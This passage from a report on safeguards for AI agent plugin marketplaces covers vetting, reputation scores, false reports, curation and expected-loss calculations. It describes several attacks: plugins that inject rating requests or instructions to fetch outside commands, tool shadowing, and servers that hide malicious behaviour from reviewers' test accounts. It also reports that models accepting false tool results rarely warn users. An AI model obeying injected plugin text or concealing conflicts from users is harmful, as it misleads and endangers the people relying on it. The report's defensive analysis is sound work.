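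The ten people who noticed know something that the other 990 don't, so a marketplace shouldn't average their reports into a score. It should investigate them. If each victim has a 1% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one of 100 victims will notice is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

provided they notice independently. Theft on a large scale is therefore much easier to deter than its invisibility to each victim suggests, as long as one well-supported report is enough to start an investigation. A publisher who targets one rich victim still faces only the 1%.

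The marketplace can also raise the chance of detection without waiting for victims. It can use plugins under an ordinary customer's name, send requests whose correct answers it knows, as Mittal suggests, and plant email addresses or passwords that nobody else has reason to use. If mail arrives at a planted address, the plugin is a strong suspect. These checks have to resemble real use because a hostile publisher may recognise a test that looks artificial.

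### Models as raters

Most of a plugin's callers are models, so asking them for ratings would produce far more data than asking people. But Yang and colleagues found that models which accepted a tool's false results rarely warned the user, even when their reasoning had mentioned a conflict. Such models would presumably rate the tool well. A hostile plugin could also include a request for a good rating in the text it returns, and some models would comply.

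More ratings from models wouldn't necessarily fix this. Mittal notes that agents with similar training data and prompts tend to fail on the same inputs, so a large majority can be confidently wrong together. A thousand ratings from copies of one model may contain little more information than a single rating, but the simple score would treat them as independent.

Models and hosts are more useful for reporting plain facts than for rating plugins. A host can log whether a call succeeded, how long it took and whether the result fitted the schema, without relying on the model's judgement. But the log doesn't show whether the answer was true, and it comes from a machine that the rater controls, so an attacker with many accounts can fake logs as easily as ratings.

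### Newcomers and false reports

Every measure that makes a new identity less valuable also hurts honest newcomers. In the illustration, cutting the value of a new identity from $8,000 to $2,000 raises the largest deterred gain from $1,005 to $4,005, but an honest new publisher also starts $6,000 worse off. Anduin gives a new provider no score until at least one customer with the right connections has tried it. The provider may wait a long time for that customer if hosts recommend only providers with scores.

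Chishti and colleagues suggest letting newcomers put up a larger deposit, start with low-risk work in a sandbox, or complete demonstration tasks. AgentValve lets a new provider buy a first connection from an account that the system trusts from the start. A deposit or fee favours people with money, and criminals may well have it. Demonstration tasks are fairer, but they show only that the newcomer can do the work. Starting with low-risk work seems the most promising, because the newcomer builds a record while there is little to steal.

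Newcomers are also the easiest targets for false reports by rivals. Ten false bad ratings would cut the score of a plugin with 40 good ratings and 2 bad ones from 0.93 to 0.76, but they would cut the score of a new plugin with 5 good ratings from 0.86 to 0.35. Accepting ratings only from accounts that have installed the plugin doesn't help much when installation is free.

AgentValve makes such attacks cost money. A bad report uses up some of the trust between honest participants, but an attacker can make one only after building its own connection by paying them for real services. If a route can have at most $H$ steps, the total damage can't exceed $H-1$ times what the attacker has paid. With a limit of five steps, an attacker who has paid $100 could destroy at most $400 of trust. Zhang and colleagues describe this damage as bounded, though a determined rival might still find the attack worth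 the money.

Large deposits make false reports more dangerous. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that the marketplace wrongly punishes an honest publisher. Honesty is then worth less, and the condition for deterrence becomes

$$G \le (p - \varepsilon)(V - V_0 + c + S)$$

Including the $97,990 deposit, a publisher found guilty loses $100,000. If one honest publisher in ten were wrongly found guilty, each honest publisher would expect to lose $10,000, as much as the whole business is worth, and would do better not to list a plugin.

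The marketplace can reduce the risk from false reports by acting quickly on mild measures and more slowly on severe ones. A credible report can be enough to pause new installations for a day or two, which affects an honest publisher relatively little. Before it takes a publisher's deposit or closes an account, the marketplace should reproduce the harmful behaviour in the exact version named in the report and hear the publisher's reply. It can also require a small deposit from anyone who reports often, and keep it if the reports turn out to be invented.

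## Choosing and combining safeguards for a marketplace

No operator can apply every safeguard to every plugin. Few hobbyists would put up a deposit to list a free weather plugin, and ClawHub has more than 60,000 listings, too many for people to read. Operators therefore have to decide who may publish, how closely to check each plugin, and what to do when a bad one gets through.

### Who may publish and what the operator checks

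ClawHub still lets almost anyone publish. According to OpenClaw's *ClawHub*, a publisher needs only a GitHub account "old enough to pass the upload gate". In February, the minimum age was one week. ClawHub's *Skill Publish Guide*, written by a user, still lists one week, but another user's guide on ClawHub quotes an error message with a 14-day minimum. An attacker could get past even the longer wait by planning ahead.

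The process after upload has changed more. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, ClawHub now runs automated security checks on each release and may keep it out of the public catalogue until they finish. The checks now include a scanner called SkillSpector as well as VirusTotal and ClawScan. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* explains that they mainly compare a plugin's stated purpose with the access it requests and the files it contains. Users see a status, from "Pass" to "Malicious", and a separate risk level for how much power the plugin would have if it worked as intended.

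OpenClaw also lets publishers attach a note explaining behaviour that ClawScan might flag, such as a weather skill's use of the network. These notes can prevent false alarms, but a hostile publisher can also use them to explain away malicious behaviour.

The official MCP Registry lists servers whose code is hosted elsewhere. It checks publishers' right to use a name but, according to its documentation, relies on others to scan the code. Its description on the package index pkg.go.dev explains that publishing as `io.github.domdomegg/my-cool-mcp` requires logging in to GitHub as domdomegg or using an automated workflow in one of that account's projects. A name based on a web domain requires proof of control over the domain. Glama's *Official MCP Registry server.json Requirements* (2026) adds that publishers must control any package their listing refers to, and that the package must come from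 a trusted public registry.

OpenAI and Anthropic run curated directories, where a reviewer decides whether to accept each plugin. OpenAI requires publishers to be verified and tool descriptions to be accurate. Anthropic (2026) also requires accurate descriptions, and reviews plugins before and after listing them. Developers must give Anthropic verified contact details, documentation and three working examples, and show that they control any domain their software connects to, although a plugin may use connectors that Anthropic has already approved.

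Several of Anthropic's rules prohibit attacks that researchers or criminals have already carried out. A plugin may not interfere with Claude's use of other tools, which is how shadowing works. It may not tell Claude to fetch instructions from outside, as AIR's brand-landingpage skill did. It also may not serve sponsored content, as money-radar did with its referral links.

These rules help only if reviewers can detect violations. Developers must supply a test account with sample data so that Anthropic can try the software, but a hostile publisher that runs the server on its own machines could program it to hide malicious behaviour whenever that account is used. Reviewers should therefore also test through ordinary accounts.

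### Who removes plugins and who bears the loss

On ClawHub, users can report a plugin, and moderators can hide it or ban its publisher. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, severe scanner findings can also lead to a hold, and a banned publisher can appeal. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* now forbids disguised installation commands, inflated download counts and floods of near-identical listings, all of which the ClawHavoc attackers used. ClawHub may act on obvious abuse without a warning.

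The MCP Registry's maintainers remove plugins by hand, and for fewer reasons. Under the registry's moderation policy, they take down only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers, and users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation". QVeris, a vendor, notes in its guide to the registry that a known vulnerability is generally not enough for removal. For further screening, the maintainers rely on package registries such as npm and PyPI, and on other marketplaces that draw on the list. That may work for malicious packages on PyPI, which researchers have sometimes identified within hours, but it doesn't help with a server that runs on the publisher's machines, because no package registry holds its code.

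Anthropic can require changes to a plugin or remove it from the company's directory. Its developer terms allow it to test listed software at any time but do not oblige it to monitor that software.

Neither Anthropic's directory policy nor ClawHub's rules on audits and moderation offer compensation to victims. OpenClaw warns that an audit doesn't guarantee safety, as OpenAI does about its "Verified" badge. In practice, the user bears the loss first and can try to recover it from the publisher, who may be anonymous. A court might still hold an operator liable, but a user can't count on that when she installs a plugin.

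### What studies of open marketplaces found

Listings go out of date when nobody keeps checking them. In an October 2025 study, Li and Gao found 1,379 dead links on four registries that index servers stored elsewhere. The share of dead links ranged from 0.14% on Pulse MCP to nearly 7% on mcp.so. MCP Store had few dead links, but 4.25% of its entries led to empty projects. The data came from June and July 2025 and did not include the official MCP Registry.

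A dead link becomes dangerous when someone else can claim the address. GitHub releases the name of a deleted account after 90 days, and 212 of the dead links pointed to account names that anyone could register. Another 304 links still worked, but only because GitHub redirected them from old account names that were also available.

Li and Gao also searched 5,659 configuration examples on mcp.so and found nine GitHub access tokens, five of which still worked. They reported the tokens to mcp.so but got no reply. When they repeated the search, they found only one token, and it had expired.

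An operator can easily automate all these checks by requesting each link, checking that the account still exists on GitHub and searching the listing for tokens. But a registry with working links isn't necessarily safe. Pulse MCP had the fewest dead links, yet 4.2% of the servers analysed there had exploitable flaws, nearly the same as on mcp.so (4.4%). MCP Store had the most empty projects, but its rate of exploitable flaws was 1.2%, which Li and Gao take as a sign of better vetting.

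The best available comparison of marketplaces with different entry rules is inconclusive about whether those rules work. *Beyond Maliciousness* scanned 3,947 skills from skillsmp and 2,362 from ClawHub in July and August 2026. According to its documentation, skillsmp scans skills when users install them. The study found no documented requirement for review before publication on ClawHub, although OpenClaw's publishing instructions describe holding some releases until automated checks finish.

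The scanner found signs of malice in 6.6% of the skillsmp listings and 3.6% of the ClawHub listings. The ClawHub rate was 6.3% in an earlier sample of 862 listings, so most of the difference appeared only when the researchers added more listings. They also sampled the two marketplaces by different measures of popularity. They conclude that the rates do not show that either marketplace's rules had an effect, and they decline to rank the two. Metano Labs, which employs most of the researchers, built the scanner, and nobody outside the company has evaluated it.

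The study's distinction between malice and power is more useful to an operator. Among listings with high or critical exposure, meaning they could do serious damage if something went wrong, 1,306 looked benign and 315 looked malicious or suspicious. A marketplace that investigates only signs of malice would ignore about four-fifths of its most powerful plugins, any of which could become dangerous after a stolen password or a bad update.

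### Open listing and curation

The main argument for open listing is that useful plugins reach people quickly. A student can publish a tool for an obscure file format without a company's approval, which might never come if reviewers have a long queue. Open listing also prevents any single company from deciding what an agent can do. Anthropic, by contrast, excludes whole categories from its directory, including standalone image generators and, without special permission, anything that moves money. It also forbids descriptions that conflict with those of other listed software. That rule can stop an impostor, but a strict reviewer could also use it against a newcomer that does the same job better.

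In the ClawHavoc campaign, one account used open listing to release hundreds of malicious skills before the marketplace had any automated screening, and users had to work out for themselves which listings were genuine. Screening has since made such a campaign harder, but an open marketplace still has to review everything strangers submit, however quickly the submissions arrive.

Curation should lead to fewer victims because reviewers can reject a plugin before anyone installs it. This hasn't been proven, because the comparison of skillsmp and ClawHub didn't include a curated directory. Curation also makes responsibility clearer, since an identifiable organisation chose to list the plugin and can answer for that decision. This benefit is smaller if the operator accepts no duty to monitor and offers no compensation.

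Curation can also make a mistake worse by giving a hostile plugin the benefit of the collection's reputation. When AIR got its skill into a popular hand-picked collection, people who would have hesitated over an unknown author may have trusted the collection.

Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) reports that Anthropic scans add-ons in its marketplace only for companies with an Enterprise plan. That plan has a minimum of 20 seats, so a ten-person company would have to pay for twice as many seats as it has people.

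Open and curated lists can work together. The MCP Registry already acts as a common index from which stricter marketplaces can select. A host could search a curated list by default and let users add plugins from the open index after a clear warning. Small publishers could still list their plugins in the open index, and most users would see only reviewed plugins. However, each operator may assume that another has checked a plugin, so its listing should name the reviewer, the review date and the version reviewed.

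### The expected loss with several layers

A simple calculation shows how safeguards add up. Let $N$ be the number of installs, $p$ the share that are of malicious plugins, $d$ the share of those that vetting catches, $s$ the chance that the agent carries out the harm, and $h$ the cost of each harm. The expected loss is

$$L = N\,p\,(1-d)\,s\,h$$

Suppose there are 10,000 installs, 1% of them malicious. Vetting catches 87% of these, the rate at which SkillDetonate detected real malicious skills. The agent carries out the harm half the time, at a cost of $2,000. Then

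$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.13 \times 0.5 \times \$2{,}000 = \$13{,}000$$

These inputs are illustrative, and only the detection rate comes from an experiment. That rate is measured per plugin, not per install, so the loss would be higher if the plugins vetting missed were more popular than the ones it caught.

We now add a sandbox that reduces each harm from $2,000 to $200. In the last column of the table, we no longer assume that review and the agent fail independently, and instead assume that malicious plugins that pass review succeed 90% of the time.

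| Safeguards | Loss if failures are independent | Loss if plugins that pass review succeed 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | No review to pass |
| Vetting | $13,000 | $23,400 |
| Sandbox | $10,000 | No review to pass |
| Vetting and sandbox | $1,300 | $2,340 |

The 90% case is realistic because reviewers and agents may share blind spots. If the agent falls for half of all malicious plugins but 90% of those that pass review, it must fall for about 44% of those that review catches. A test on a mix of the two would still give an average of 50%, so an operator could easily overlook the problem. The operator has to test agents on malicious plugins that the reviewer has missed to measure how often they fall for plugins that pass review.

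The sandbox figure is also optimistic, since a sandbox can't stop false prerequisites or plugins that misuse the access they need. If the sandbox reduced the harm from only half of the successful attacks, the loss with both safeguards would be $7,150 instead of $1,300.

Even so, a sandbox changes how strict vetting should be. At SkillDetonate's false-positive rate of 2%, vetting would block 198 of the 9,900 harmless installs. Vetting prevents $87,000 of losses without a sandbox, or about $439 per harmless install blocked, but only $8,700, or about $44, with one. If just 0.16% of installs were malicious, the figures per blocked install would fall to about $70 and $7. A marketplace that can rely on its hosts to contain plugins therefore has less reason to tolerate false alarms, at least for plugins that a sandbox can contain well.

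Based on the same numbers, an operator that reimbursed every victim would pay an average of $1.30 per install with vetting alone and 13 cents with both safeguards. An operator that had to pay would have a strong reason to improve its reviews and insist on sandboxes, but also a reason to turn away unknown publishers. It would also need a way to fund the reimbursements. ClawHub couldn't use a share of sales because it has no paid skills.

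### Safeguards for three kinds of plugin

A plugin that only reads public data, such as a weather service, can do relatively little damage, so an open listing with an automated scan is usually enough. The host should run its code in a container that can reach only the address it needs, and limit requests to short fields such as a place and a date. Structured listings help the model choose such a plugin by what it can do rather than by promotional claims.

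Anthropic requires MCP servers to label their tools as read-only or destructive where applicable. But the publisher writes the labels, so the host has to enforce them. Labels and containers can't detect false data, so a user about to make an expensive decision should check the figures behind it against an independent source.

Plugins that handle credentials, such as those for email or databases, are worth reviewing by hand. *Beyond Maliciousness* found 397 listings, about 6% of its sample, that could both access credentials and send data over the network. Reviewing them all at 15 minutes each would take about 100 hours. The marketplace should identify the publisher, and the host should pin the reviewed version and request a new review when the plugin changes.

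Pinning also has to cover the other software a plugin depends on. Of the 2,871 listings in the study that declared such dependencies, 99% left at least one without a fixed version. The user can limit the damage a plugin can do by giving it a revocable credential that covers only the task, such as a database key for one table. Since a plugin may still misuse the access it has, the marketplace should keep testing it with planted email addresses after approval.

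The two kinds of marketplace have different rules for plugins that spend money. Anthropic keeps them out of its directory unless it gives written permission. ClawHub forbids spending tools that lack "clear human approval", so it can still accept those that ask for it. Excluding these plugins makes sense if a directory can't verify how their payments work, but people who want one may get it from somewhere with weaker checks.

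A marketplace that accepts payment plugins should require everything it asks of credential plugins, plus a spending limit that neither the plugin nor the model can change. The user's bank or the host would enforce a monthly total and a list of approved recipients, and any payment outside those limits would need an approval that shows the recipient and the amount. With a monthly total of $200, a hostile plugin could take at most $200 a month from one user's account without such an approval, even if it had fooled both the reviewer and the model.

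The total could still be large if the plugin were popular, since 5,000 users with a limit of $200 a month would have $1 million at risk every month. The marketplace could restrict a new publisher to 50 users at first, which would limit theft to $10,000 a month. It could also ask for a $10,000 deposit and raise the user limit as the publisher built a record of honest payments.
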